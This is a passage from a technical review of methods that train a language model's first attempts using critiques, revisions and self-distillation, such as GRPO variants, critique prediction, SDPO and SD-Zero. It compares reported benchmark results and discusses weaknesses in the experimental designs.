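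Long answers make this far worse because the per-token ratios multiply. On AIME 2024, the log-probabilities with and without feedback differed by an average of only 0.13 per token. Over a whole answer the difference was 142, so the two probabilities differed by a factor of more than 10⁶¹. Song and colleagues tried two ways of capping the ratios, but training remained unstable, so they left the correction out.

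Without the correction, the update no longer follows the drafter's expected reward exactly and instead pulls the drafter towards the reviser. The paper treats this as a small bias worth accepting. The bias may even help, because the full correction gives very little weight to revisions the drafter would hardly ever have written, which are the ones the critique made possible.

### First attempts after training

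The trained model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques. In Knights and Knaves, the model uses five people's statements about one another to work out which of them are lying. In Binary Matrix, it finds the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero, and in Shortest Path, it finds a route through a grid with obstacles. Each puzzle had 200 test problems. The two maths rows differ only in their training problems, which came from DAPO for one and DeepMath for the other.

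| First-attempt score | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 (DAPO) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH-500 (DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

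On the Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path tasks, training over two attempts improved first answers a lot, but no more than training on single answers. The critiques improved first answers only when training turned them into a target for the drafter.

Binary Matrix is a large exception. Two-attempt training alone reached 95.0%, compared with 12.5% for single-attempt training. The untrained model was right about once in a thousand tries, so fewer than 1% of groups of eight drafts would contain a right answer for GRPO to reward. A critique and a second try probably helped the model find a working procedure, which it could then use from the prompt alone. Luck may also matter when early successes are so rare, and the paper gives only one score per method.

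*Progress-SQL* (2026) reports a similar effect for database queries. Its model trains over several turns with diagnostic feedback on the structure of each query. After training, the model's first queries contain fewer structural errors, even without the feedback. *Progress-SQL* suggests that the model has internalised debugging patterns. Ordinary reinforcement learning could also reduce such errors, so the important comparison is with a model trained on single attempts.

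The gains in competition maths were much smaller. Self-distillation beat single-attempt GRPO by 2.2 and 4.0 points on MATH-500, and critique prediction beat it by 4.1 and 7.8. On AIME 2024, the largest gain over single-attempt GRPO was 3.0 points, which is less than the value of one of its 30 problems.

Before training, Llama scored 58.3% on MATH-500 when it revised its answers using the large model's critiques. Self-distillation brought its first attempts to 54.8% or 59.8%, depending on the training problems. This fits the theoretical prediction that first attempts can come close to the second attempts from before training. But GRPO on single answers had already reached 52.6% and 55.8%, so revisions account for only a small part of the improvement.

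Second attempts improved too. On Knights and Knaves, the score after a critique was 63.6% with two-attempt GRPO, 89.6% with self-distillation and 91.0% with critique prediction. The gain from revising was 28.4 points with GRPO but 9.4 and 3.0 with the other two methods, mainly because fewer of their drafts were wrong. Assuming revision never made a right draft wrong, the three methods fixed 44%, 47% and 25% of wrong drafts, though the last figure is based on only about 24 drafts. The same calculation for MATH-500 with DAPO training gives 35%, 39% and 47%. So the training that improved first drafts did not generally make models worse at revising.

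In creative writing, single-attempt GRPO raised a model judge's average score on LitBench, a set of story prompts, from 4.20 out of 10 to 6.83, and self-distillation raised it to 8.80. A method that rewrites the prompt without changing the model reached 8.25, so much of the gain on this test may come from telling the model more clearly what a good story needs. Self-distillation's lead over GRPO was smaller on WritingBench, which covers more kinds of writing, with scores of 6.71 and 5.92.

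### What the critique adds

Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques matters by replacing each one with a sentence indicating only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on MATH-500 and on Knights and Knaves. With two-attempt GRPO, the change made little difference to first attempts on Knights and Knaves, as one would expect if critiques hardly affect how that method trains first attempts.

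Rejection sampling, which added a fine-tuning loss on correct revisions, also did worse than self-distillation, even when self-distillation used the average of the revisions as its baseline. Wrong revisions therefore seem to carry useful information, although the size of that effect depends on how strongly each method weights its losses.

These tests don't show that explaining the error is what helps, because a critique can also contain the solution. In the paper's Shortest Path example, the large model lists every cell on a valid route to the destination. In a maths example, it corrects an addition and states the final answer. The large model did not receive an answer key, but it is much stronger than Llama, and replacing its critique with a sentence saying "incorrect" removes both the solution and the explanation. Two controls are missing: training Llama directly on the large model's own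 answers, and keeping the critiques but removing any solutions from them.

The reward also depends only on the final answer, so a poor revision can count as a good example. In the published Knights and Knaves example, the revision proposes a truth table and a search for contradictions, carries out neither, and then gives the right assignment. Self-distillation would raise the probability of that whole text. Over many problems, unsupported guesses should succeed less often than sound reasoning, but the method does not distinguish between them when the answer is right.

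### Learning to predict the critique

Critique prediction had the best first-attempt scores on all three puzzles and on MATH-500, although it doesn't use revisions as targets for the first answer. The model reads the problem and one of its own answers and learns to write the critic's comments. The loss is computed only on the critique's tokens, so the model isn't rewarded for repeating its mistakes. This loss is used alongside two-attempt reinforcement learning, so the difference in scores from two-attempt GRPO is largely due to the critiques.

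Learning to criticise could improve drafting partly because it lets a model learn from failed drafts. Song and colleagues prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate of ε, it takes on the order of 1/ε attempts just to determine reliably which way to move the model's parameters along a given direction. At the untrained model's success rate on Binary Matrix, that is about 1,000 attempts. A critique provides a training signal at every token, even when all the drafts fail.

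They also argue that rewards may affect only a few aspects of the model's internal representation of a problem, whereas critiques affect more. To predict the comment "you never checked the cell below", the model needs to represent that cell and whether the path can pass through it. The drafter uses the same representation. The proof covers a simplified model early in training, while its answers still come from the original distribution. It shows that critiques change the representation in directions that rewards barely affect, but not that these changes improve the answers.

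A simpler explanation is that the critiques contain solutions. A model that learns to predict a critique listing the right route also learns to find that route, though with a failed draft in its context. Under both explanations, a stronger critic should help more.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an outside test in *MulFeRL*. They trained two Qwen models on 4,000 maths problems, with GPT-4o as the critic for the methods that needed one, and tested first answers on five maths sets and three sets of science and general questions. The table gives the averages.

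| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 50.3% |
| Fine-tuning on right first answers | 32.1% | 52.3% |
| Fine-tuning on answers revised after critiques | 33.6% | 53.1% |
| GRPO | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| GRPO with critique prediction | 39.1% | 62.8% |
| MulFeRL | 46.3% | 68.4% |

Critique prediction made almost no difference to one model and added 1.5 points to the other, so the large gains on puzzles don't carry over to every model and task. The critic's strength also mattered. When the untrained Qwen3-4B supplied the critiques, critique prediction scored 59.7%, below GRPO without critiques.

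Critique prediction may also help a model revise unaided, because the trained model can write its own critiques. Song and colleagues let their models critique and revise their own answers for up to five rounds on Knights and Knaves and MATH-500. Adding critique prediction gave larger improvements than only rewarding critiques that led to correct revisions, and most of the benefit came in the first few rounds.

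### Feedback where every draft fails

GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when all the drafts are wrong, so critiques should be most valuable there. MulFeRL, Li and colleagues' own method, uses critiques only in this case. The model writes eight answers, and if all fail, the critic summarises what went wrong and the model writes eight more. They can repeat this once. If the new answers include both right and wrong ones, GRPO compares them with one another. If all eight are right, comparing them with one another gives no signal, so training compares them with the previous failed group.

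In that comparison, the probabilities of the right answers are computed with the feedback in context, while the probabilities of the original failed drafts are computed without it. The update therefore doesn't directly train the model to write the revision from the prompt alone. GRPO on the mixed groups also includes the feedback in context. Yet first answers written without feedback scored an average of 6.7 and 7.1 points higher than with GRPO.

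This conflicts with the claim that practicing revision does little for first answers unless a separate step trains the drafter on the revisions. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.8% without the feedback rounds, 76.1% with them, and 78.7% with both the feedback rounds and the comparison with failed drafts. Ordinary prompting still gave 77.7%, so the transfer can't come mainly from MulFeRL's format, which puts feedback in a fixed slot inside the model's reasoning and leaves the slot empty for first answers. The format may still help by making revising and first answering look much alike. MulFeRL generates up to 24 answers for a difficult prompt where GRPO generates eight, so some of its advantage may come from extra sampling.

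GOLF, from *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), trains the first answer more directly. It puts all the failed drafts for a prompt and their critiques in one context, so the reviser can combine ideas from several attempts. If every draft failed, one successful revision replaces a failed draft in the group. In a group of eight, this raises the average reward from 0 to 0.125, and GOLF trains on the revision as an answer to the original prompt, with a weight of 0.875. Unlike RLTF, GOLF keeps a form of importance weighting. It applies the weighting token by token and replaces each ratio u with u/(u + 0.1), which stays below 1.

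Qwen3-8B's first answers scored as follows on three sets of competition problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 19.6% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the best revisions | 42.1% | 27.5% | 67.8% |
| GRPO | 55.1% | 38.0% | 78.6% |
| GOLF | 58.5% | 41.7% | 80.7% |

Most of the improvement again came from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the revisions added two to four points. On these problems the critic could see the answer key, so it had external feedback. The fine-tuning baseline did much worse than GRPO, but the comparison is unequal because reinforcement learning keeps generating new answers as the model improves.

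A fairer test on chat and writing tasks changed only how GOLF trained the model on revisions. Adding the revisions to the reinforcement-learning groups gave scores 37.1% higher on average than fine-tuning on them. Adding revisions only when drafts were failing also worked better than adding them to every group, as expected from the argument for comparing revisions with drafts.

GOLF also trains the revising step, and its revised answers scored higher than GRPO's. On three subjects from RefineBench, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score after revising without feedback was 24.3% with GRPO and 28.4% with GOLF. When the model could see the checklist, the scores were 42.8% with GRPO and 57.1% with GOLF. These scores are for the final answers, so better first drafts may account for part of the difference.

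*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) groups the drafts and revisions for each prompt and compares them all with a shared average. If 30% of the drafts and 95% of the revisions were right, that average would be 62.5%. Before scaling, a right answer would get a weight of 0.375 and a wrong one −0.625, whether it was a draft or a revision. The method also trains the model to revise when shown feedback. Across ten tasks that involve simulating or understanding people, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.726 out of 1 with this method and 0.678 with GRPO. The method did slightly worse than GRPO on two of the tasks, playing literary characters and imitating students' mistakes.

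### Drafts and revisions as preference pairs

The draft can also serve as the rejected answer in a preference pair, with the revision as the preferred answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) only has to make the revision more probable relative to the draft, so the revision can become less probable as long as the draft's probability falls faster.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with objectives that also specify whether each answer's probability should rise or fall. One version, APO-zero, raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Another, APO-down, lowers both, with a larger drop for the rejected answer. It is meant for cases where the model already writes better answers than the preferred one.

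The training data came from 32,000 prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the drafts, and GPT-4 Turbo improved each with as few changes as possible, a procedure called CLAIR. For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo also answered the same prompts from scratch. The table shows how much Llama's score changed from its initial 40.5% on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The first number is for the best of 18 checkpoints saved during training, and the number in brackets is the average over all 18.

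| Preferred answer | Fine-tuning on it alone | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision of the draft | +2.7 (+0.9) | +5.1 (+2.8) | +6.0 (+4.4) |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | +5.1 (+2.7) | −3.1 (−4.4) | −4.9 (−12.0) |

Adding the draft as a rejected answer more than doubled the best gain from fine-tuning when the preferred answers were revisions, but it made the model worse when they were GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. A stronger model wrote the preferred answers in both cases, so the contrast seems to have been useful because the revisions were similar to the drafts.

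When a revision keeps most of the draft, the two differ mainly where the revision is better. Training on the comparison raises the probability of the revision and lowers that of the draft. At the start of training, these effects cancel on any opening text the two share, so the update concentrates on what follows. With fine-tuning on the revision alone, much of the training is on text the model would have written anyway. If the draft and revision have little in common, training on the comparison may teach the model to imitate or avoid features unrelated to quality.

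The paper's main result is that training on pairs gained 7.65 points on an earlier version of the test, while fine-tuning on revisions gained only 0.65. The 0.65 figure is doubtful because the paper lists identical fine-tuning results for a different data set. The best-checkpoint scores are probably somewhat too high, but training on pairs also did better on the averages over all checkpoints.

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, found a similar pattern when the model revised its own answers. People marked the passages they liked and disliked in 277 answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and said why. Llama then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. The scores are Elo ratings from 263 human comparisons of first answers to new prompts.

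| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Fine-tuning on the final revisions | 1377 |
| Preference pairs of two separate answers | 1465 |
| Fine-tuning, then pairs of draft and final revision | 1612 |
| Fine-tuning, then pairs for every rewriting step | 1634 |

Fine-tuning on the revisions had no measurable effect. Preference training the same model further on pairs of draft and revision raised its rating by 235 points, enough to win about four comparisons in five. The confidence intervals are wide, and 277 examples may have been too few for fine-tuning. But preference training used the same revisions, so contrasting them with the drafts improved the model more than fine-tuning on the revisions alone.

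Rewriting one passage at a time gave 1,303 pairs, but the extra pairs added only 22 points, which is not statistically significant. CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO could also break down completely on pairs that differed by a single rewrite. APO-down worked best for their revision pairs, although it had lowered the model's score when D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used it with GPT-4 Turbo's revisions. The best objective therefore depends on how good the revisions are compared with what the model already writes, which a developer has to check before training.

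## Token-by-token training of the drafter by the reviser

On-policy self-distillation needs only the draft, not the finished revision that preference pairs require. The reviser, with feedback in its context, scores each token of the draft, and training moves the drafter's probabilities towards the reviser's.

### How the reviser scores a draft

Robert and Qader trace the method to three older ones. Fine-tuning on finished answers gives the model a target at every token, but the model didn't write those answers, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own text. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers but gives a single reward for hundreds of tokens. In on-policy distillation, a larger model scores every token that the smaller one writes, so the larger model must run throughout training. Self-distillation replaces the larger model with a copy of the model in training that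 is given more information.

Write x for the prompt, f for the feedback, hₜ for the part of the draft before token t, and π for the model's probabilities. The loss for one draft is

loss = sum over t of KL( π(· | x, hₜ) ‖ π(· | x, f, hₜ) ).

The first distribution in the divergence is the drafter's, and the second is the reviser's. Both models predict the next token from the same beginning of the draft, but training updates only the drafter. The divergence is large where the drafter assigns high probability to a token and the reviser assigns it low probability.

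In the coat problem, suppose the drafter has written "20% of" and gives the next token a probability of 0.9 of being "80" and 0.1 of being "the", as in "the original price". The reviser, which has read the critique, gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence at this position is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. At most earlier positions the two probably agree, so the loss is near zero and the drafter keeps its wording.

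Each possible next token effectively gets its own weight, the logarithm of the ratio of the reviser's probability to the drafter's. Here the weight is −1.5 for "80" and +2.1 for "the". GRPO would instead give every token of the wrong answer the same negative weight, including those in its correct steps.

This loss rewards the drafter for writing what the reviser would write next and has no term for the right answer, so accuracy improves only if the reviser's likely next tokens lead to right answers. The reviser processes the finished draft in a single pass without generating any text, which takes much less compute than writing a revision.

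The timing of the correction matters because once the draft contains "20% of 80 is", the obvious next token is "16" with or without the critique. If the reviser doesn't assign a low probability to the mistake itself, it may assign a high probability to everything that follows from it.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, show how this might go wrong with a stronger teacher. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 904 maths problems that it often failed. In the main experiments, a 4-billion-parameter teacher scored its answers without seeing any feedback. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, including some with other teachers, even as the student's predictions moved closer to the teacher's. The same training program raised a smaller model's score on GSM8K from 43.6% to 48.2% when the training problems were not mostly ones the model failed.

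They attribute this to the teacher continuing an error that is already in the beginning instead of correcting it. The results support the direction of the effect more than its size, since the untrained student's score alone ranged from 40.0% to 46.7% on the 30 test problems. Feedback might help here because it gives the reviser a reason to correct the error, which this teacher lacked.

### SDPO and feedback from running programs

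*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, January 2026) introduced self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). In the paper's simplest example, a user asks for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B writes one that includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With that feedback in its context, and without anyone writing a corrected function, the model's probabilities shift away from the draft at only a few tokens, towards a range that stops before n.

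For programming problems, the feedback can include error messages and failed tests. If another of the model's attempts at the same problem has passed, the reviser can see that program too. To make training more stable, Hübotter and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with a symmetric version and kept the reviser from changing too quickly.

Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of a recent set of LiveCodeBench problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. But training and testing seem to have used the same 131 problems, with half of the tests for each program hidden during training. If so, the model wrote better programs for problems it had practised on, and the scores are little evidence of how it would do on new ones.

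On science questions, the researchers did keep separate test problems. After five hours of training, Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% in chemistry with SDPO and 74.5% with GRPO, but in biology GRPO did better, with 59.9% to SDPO's 56.8%. These tasks had no written feedback, so when a draft failed, the reviser was given only a correct answer from another attempt. In mathematics, self-distillation has sometimes lowered accuracy.

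In the programming experiment, Hübotter and colleagues also trained the model directly on revisions. They had the original reviser write answers, then fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. The model's first attempts then scored 42.7%, almost the same as the reviser's 42.5% before training. The theory of direct training predicts roughly this result, although discarding the wrong answers could have raised the score.

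SDPO's 48.8% is well above the original reviser's score. A reviser with frozen parameters also brought the drafter to 48.8%, so the advantage didn't depend on updating the reviser. But the frozen reviser still received fresh feedback throughout training, including correct programs that the improving drafter had just found. The fine-tuning data came from the start of training and included none of those programs, which may account for part of the gap.

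To separate the value of the feedback from the value of scoring each token, Hübotter and colleagues tested a version of SDPO that averaged the weights over the whole answer, so that every token received the same weight, as in GRPO. This version beat GRPO, which suggests that the feedback was useful even without scoring each token. Using separate weights for each token improved the results further.

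They also varied what the reviser saw. The next table shows its accuracy before training and the drafter's accuracy after 60 training steps.

| What the reviser saw | Reviser before training | Drafter after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A right program by the same model, if there was one | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the full draft | 39.3% | 44.5% |

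Error messages hardly improved the reviser's own answers when its input already included a correct program, but they raised the trained drafter's score by 5.7 points. A reviser's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it trains a drafter. Adding the full draft to the reviser's input made the results worse. The reviser's new programs then produced the same test output as the draft 30.0% of the time, up from 10.1%, so it seems to have copied more of the draft and corrected less of it.

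The benefit also depends on the model's strength. SDPO beat GRPO by a large margin with the bigger Qwen3 models and by a slight one with the smaller ones, but it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A weak model may not be able to infer from an error message what it should have written. Mixing SDPO's weights with GRPO's helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score.

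In a final experiment, the model trained on a single hard problem, updating its parameters after each failed attempt. It found a solution in about a third as many attempts as when it sampled independently or revised in a conversation that included the earlier feedback. The model had no correct answer to learn from before its first success, so feedback on failures must have been enough to improve its later first drafts.

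### SD-Zero and the two skills

*Self-Distillation Zero*, or SD-Zero (He, Kaur and colleagues, April 2026), provides better evidence because it reports scores for both drafting and revising after each phase of training. The reviser gets minimal feedback. The draft is checked against an answer key, and the reviser then sees a fixed sentence that introduces a rephrasing of the solution if the draft was right, or a fresh start if it was wrong.

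Phase one trains the model to revise. The model answered 10,000 questions once each, getting about half of them right, and then wrote three revisions of every answer. He and colleagues kept about 6,000 records in which the revision was right. They fine-tuned the model on these with two losses added together. With d for the draft, s for the fixed sentence and y for the revision, the losses are

revision loss = −log p(y | x, d, s)

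generation loss = −log p(d, s, y | x).

He and colleagues' generation loss trains the model on the draft, the sentence and the revision as one text, although they describe it as training the model to answer correctly from the prompt alone. This is whole-sequence training, so the model is also trained to write its wrong drafts. The part of this loss computed on the revision is the same as the revision loss, so adding the two losses counts the revision twice and the draft and the sentence once.

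Phase two uses 9,000 new questions and one draft for each. The reviser from phase one, now frozen, reads the whole draft and the fixed sentence, then scores the draft token by token. The drafter starts from the same parameters and learns to match those scores.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, including versions with parts of the training removed. The average covers six maths and two programming tests. He and colleagues trained separate models for maths and programming. Every method in the table started from the same untrained model.

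| Training | Average, first attempts | AIME 2024, first attempt | AIME 2024, revised | Revision gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 59.6% | 60.7% | 1.1 |
| Phase one, revision loss only | 52.2% | 62.1% | 66.7% | 4.6 |
| Phase one, generation loss only | 56.4% | 65.4% | 67.9% | 2.5 |
| Phase one, both losses | 57.6% | 66.7% | 71.7% | 5.0 |
| Phase two only | 51.4% | 61.2% | 62.2% | 1.0 |
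| Both phases | 60.3% | 68.3% | 73.6% | 5.3 |

The revision loss alone gave the model most of the revising skill but added only 2.4 points to its average first-attempt score. The generation loss alone added 6.6 points to first attempts but left revising fairly weak. The first result isolates the effect of training the revising step, and its small gain in drafting is similar to what Kumar and colleagues measured when they fine-tuned Gemini on corrections.

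That second result is odd, because the generation loss contains the revision loss. If the prompts had the same format in both, the two models were trained on the same revisions. Perhaps training on the drafts interfered with learning to revise, or the formats differed. The 2.1-point difference in revision gain between the two models may also be partly due to chance, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and the roughly 1,000 trials must include many attempts at each.

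After phase one, the model had learned to write a draft, express doubt about it and start again within a single answer, so its first attempts were not drafts in the ordinary sense. Their average length on AIME 2024 grew from 3,708 tokens to 8,458. Some of the gain in the first-attempt score must come from revisions within those answers.

Phase two shortened the average first attempt to 3,518 tokens, less than half its length after phase one and slightly below its length before any training. Yet accuracy on AIME 2024 was 8.7 points higher than in the untrained model. Longer answers can't explain that improvement, so the final model writes better first attempts. It also announced fresh starts less often, after these announcements had become common in phase one.

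The model did not get worse at revising during phase two. Its revision gain was 5.0 points before that phase and 5.3 after it, although fewer wrong drafts were left to fix. The final model's revisions were also shorter than the untrained model's, averaging 3,314 tokens instead of 5,098.

Phase two on its own raised the average score by only 1.6 points and left the revision gain unchanged, presumably because the drafter had little to learn from an untrained reviser. It is less clear how much revising practice is needed. Moving 3,000 questions from phase two to phase one improved the phase-one model by only 0.2 points and lowered the final score from 60.3% to 59.1%.

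The revision figures may overstate how much revision helps. In the test, as in training, the model was told from the answer key whether its first attempt was right, and Huang, Chen and colleagues had found that this inflates revision gains. He et al. argue that their model corrects its mistakes rather than merely answering again, but they don't compare its revisions with fresh attempts at the same failed problems. The final model solved 86.7% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in eight tries, compared with 68.3% on an average try, so a fresh attempt would often have succeeded too.

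They also report a "correction rate" of 16.7% for the final model and 2.7% for the untrained one. This rate is the revision gain divided by the share of first attempts that were wrong. The gain subtracts newly broken answers from newly fixed ones, so the true fix rate is at least as high as the correction rate.

SD-Zero did better on average than alternatives that generated roughly the same amount of text. Qwen3-4B reached 53.1% with GRPO and 54.3% with fine-tuning on its own correct first answers. However, GRPO saw each question only once and might have improved with more training. On new problems from the maths training collection, GRPO scored higher than SD-Zero, 62.9% to 60.4%. SD-Zero raised the average of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 41.1% to 50.3% after phase one and 51.5% after phase two, so 9.2 of the 10.4 points gained came before any token-by-token scoring.

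A smaller experiment by He and colleagues tested direct training on revisions. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B solved 41.0% of Countdown problems, which require combining given numbers to reach a target. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct first answers raised this to 55.2%, and fine-tuning on its correct revisions raised it to 63.0%. When wrong revisions were left in the data, the score was only 52.9%. Correct revisions also worked slightly better than correct answers from GPT-4o, which gave 61.7%. Revisions can therefore be better direct training data than first attempts, but much of the benefit comes from filtering out the wrong ones.

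### Feedback aligned with the model's own steps

The only feedback SD-Zero's reviser gets is whether the draft was right. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) asked what a more detailed critique should look like. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 hard maths problems in three ways. The first used GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. In the second, a reviser with a reference solution scored the drafts. In the third, the reviser read a critique that followed the draft step by step.

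A frozen 32-billion-parameter model with access to the reference solution wrote the critiques. It was instructed to copy the draft's correct steps nearly word for word, replace the first wrong step with a correct one in the same style, and continue from there. The wrong step didn't appear in the critique. For the coat problem, such a critique would keep any correct opening, replace "20% of 80 is 16" with "80 is 80% of the original price", and finish the calculation in the draft's notation.

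| Training | Average accuracy | Majority vote over 12 answers | Solved at least once in 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Reviser with a reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Reviser with a step-aligned critique | 35.8% | 56.7% | 90.0% |

Average accuracy was 5.27 points higher with the aligned critique than with the reference solution, and 16.11 points higher than with GRPO. The test had only 30 problems, so 5.27 points is about one and a half problems. Kara and Ersoy also used the test problems themselves to choose the best checkpoint separately for each score, which makes every score somewhat too high. By the end of training, self-distillation's lead over GRPO had shrunk to around 8 points.

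Only the reviser used a mode meant for long reasoning, so part of the lead over GRPO may come from that difference, as in the experiment by Zhang, Chow and colleagues. The 5.27-point lead over the reference solution is smaller but more informative, because both revisers used the same mode.

Kara and Ersoy looked at the weights on individual tokens to see why alignment might help. A reference solution may use different notation or a different method from the draft. A reviser given one put negative weights on tokens throughout a fully correct draft, so training would push the model away from correct steps. When given an aligned critique instead, the reviser put positive weights on the same draft. In a draft with one wrong step, the negative weights were concentrated around that step.

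The weights depended on what the critique repeated. If the critique confirmed that a step was correct without copying it, the reviser tended to write the step differently, and the weights turned negative. If the critique quoted a mistake before correcting it, the reviser tended to repeat the mistake, and the weights on the wrong tokens became positive. Training would then have reinforced the error that the critique pointed out.

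The proposed cause is the induction head, a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Quoting a mistake can therefore make the model more likely to repeat it. Kara and Ersoy didn't look inside the model to check, but this explanation fits SDPO's results, in which showing the reviser the full draft lowered the drafter's final score from 48.3% to 44.5%.

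It may also explain why SD-Zero needs its first phase. The reviser reads the entire wrong draft before scoring it, so an untrained model would tend to copy the draft. Phase one trains it to write something different after the sentence that marks a fresh start. He and colleagues found that the trained reviser's disagreement was concentrated on a small share of tokens in wrong drafts and spread more evenly in right ones. In their example, tokens from a faulty symmetry argument became less probable, and tokens from a correct approach using coordinates became more probable.

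### Small corrections and rewritten answers

These results suggest two reasons why a few corrections to the model's own wording may improve first attempts more than a rewritten answer does. One, which also applies to preference pairs, is that a rewritten answer changes notation, order and phrasing along with the mistake, so much of the training has nothing to do with the error.

The other reason is that scored drafts give the drafter practice at continuing its own text. Training on a finished revision may instead teach it to continue an opening it is unlikely to write.

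*ReTeach* (Tang, Li and Yu, 2026) applies this idea without an outside critic. When Qwen3-8B fails a problem, it reflects on the failed attempt and tries again, up to twice. Even if a retry succeeds, the drafter doesn't train on it. Instead, the reviser rescores the original draft with the earlier failures and the latest reflection in its context. The successful retry only indicates that this context is useful.

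Average accuracy over six tests of maths, science and tool use was 61.9% before training, 64.1% with GRPO and 65.5% with ReTeach. On physics questions, ReTeach scored 64.2%, ReTeach without written reflections scored 62.9%, and GRPO scored 62.0%. The reflections therefore seem to account for more than half of ReTeach's lead in physics, though differences of this size are close to the variation between training runs. Tang and colleagues did not also train the model directly on the successful retries, so their results don't show whether that works better than token-by-token training. Their reviser also has the wrong draft in its context and still helps, so copying can't always be a serious problem.

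The reviser sometimes corrects a large share of the draft's tokens. In *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026), an informed copy of the model scored actions in several simulated environments. In ALFWorld, where the model does household tasks through text commands, the copy's most likely token differed from the one the model had written less than about 7% of the time. In ScienceWorld, a set of simple science experiments, it differed 40% to 55% of the time. With that much disagreement, scoring the draft in effect pushes the model towards a different answer.

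Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangling Self-Distillation* that rewritten answers can then work better. They did 1,200 training runs with two small models, and the reviser had a reference answer in all of them. In half of the runs, the reviser scored answers written by the drafter. In the other half, the reviser wrote the answers and the drafter learned to match the reviser's token probabilities on them. On ordinary tasks, such as chemistry questions, who wrote the answer made little difference.

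Two of the tasks contradicted what the models had learned before. In one, all numbers were in base nine, although the prompt didn't mention this. In the other, the directions on a map were rotated by 90 degrees. On these tasks, training on answers written by the reviser increased the improvement in accuracy by a median of 8 points. A drafter that calculates in base ten seldom writes the beginning of a base-nine calculation, so the reviser can seldom show how to continue one.

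Zuin and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers improved accuracy more than the other methods did on most tasks, though it usually did more damage to the model's other abilities. They used complete reference answers instead of critiques, but their result probably applies to critiques that call for a new approach. A critique that corrects one step leaves most of the draft usable, but if the whole plan is wrong, a written revision may be the better training example.

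All of this assumes that the reviser's scores reflect where the draft went wrong. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. Qiu and Agarwal tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, giving the reviser a worked solution and having it continue from drafts that already contained an error. It recovered 74.5% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% to 66.0% without the solution. But it could reach the right answer without recognising the drafter's mistake, since it noticed only 13.0% to 25.5% of the errors when asked whether the beginning of a draft was correct so far.

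Qiu and Agarwal also tested whether the reviser's token probabilities, as distinct from its explicit verdicts, could be used to identify the best of several continuations. In the smallest model, the reviser's choice led to a right answer 5.7 percentage points more often than the drafter's own choice. The two larger models showed no reliable difference.

They then trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models on verified corrections. Some versions scored slightly higher than ordinary self-distillation when answering from the prompt alone. None got better at recovering from a draft with an error in it, and training on more correction data could lower accuracy more broadly. So a model can learn to predict corrections during training and still not make them in its own answers. The reviser in this audit read a worked solution that didn't refer to the draft, so critiques that identify the draft's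 mistake might work better.

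## What disappears when doubts and wrong turns are edited out

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working before it answers, and it often critiques and revises its own attempts in that working. On the coat problem, it might reach 96 dollars, write "Wait, the shop took 20% off the original price", divide 80 by 0.8, and check that 20% of 100 is 20 before answering 100 dollars. Its "first draft" could mean the incorrect first candidate answer of 96 dollars or the correct final output of 100 dollars. First-attempt scores for reasoning models are normally based on the final output, so they include the effect of any revising the model did along the way.

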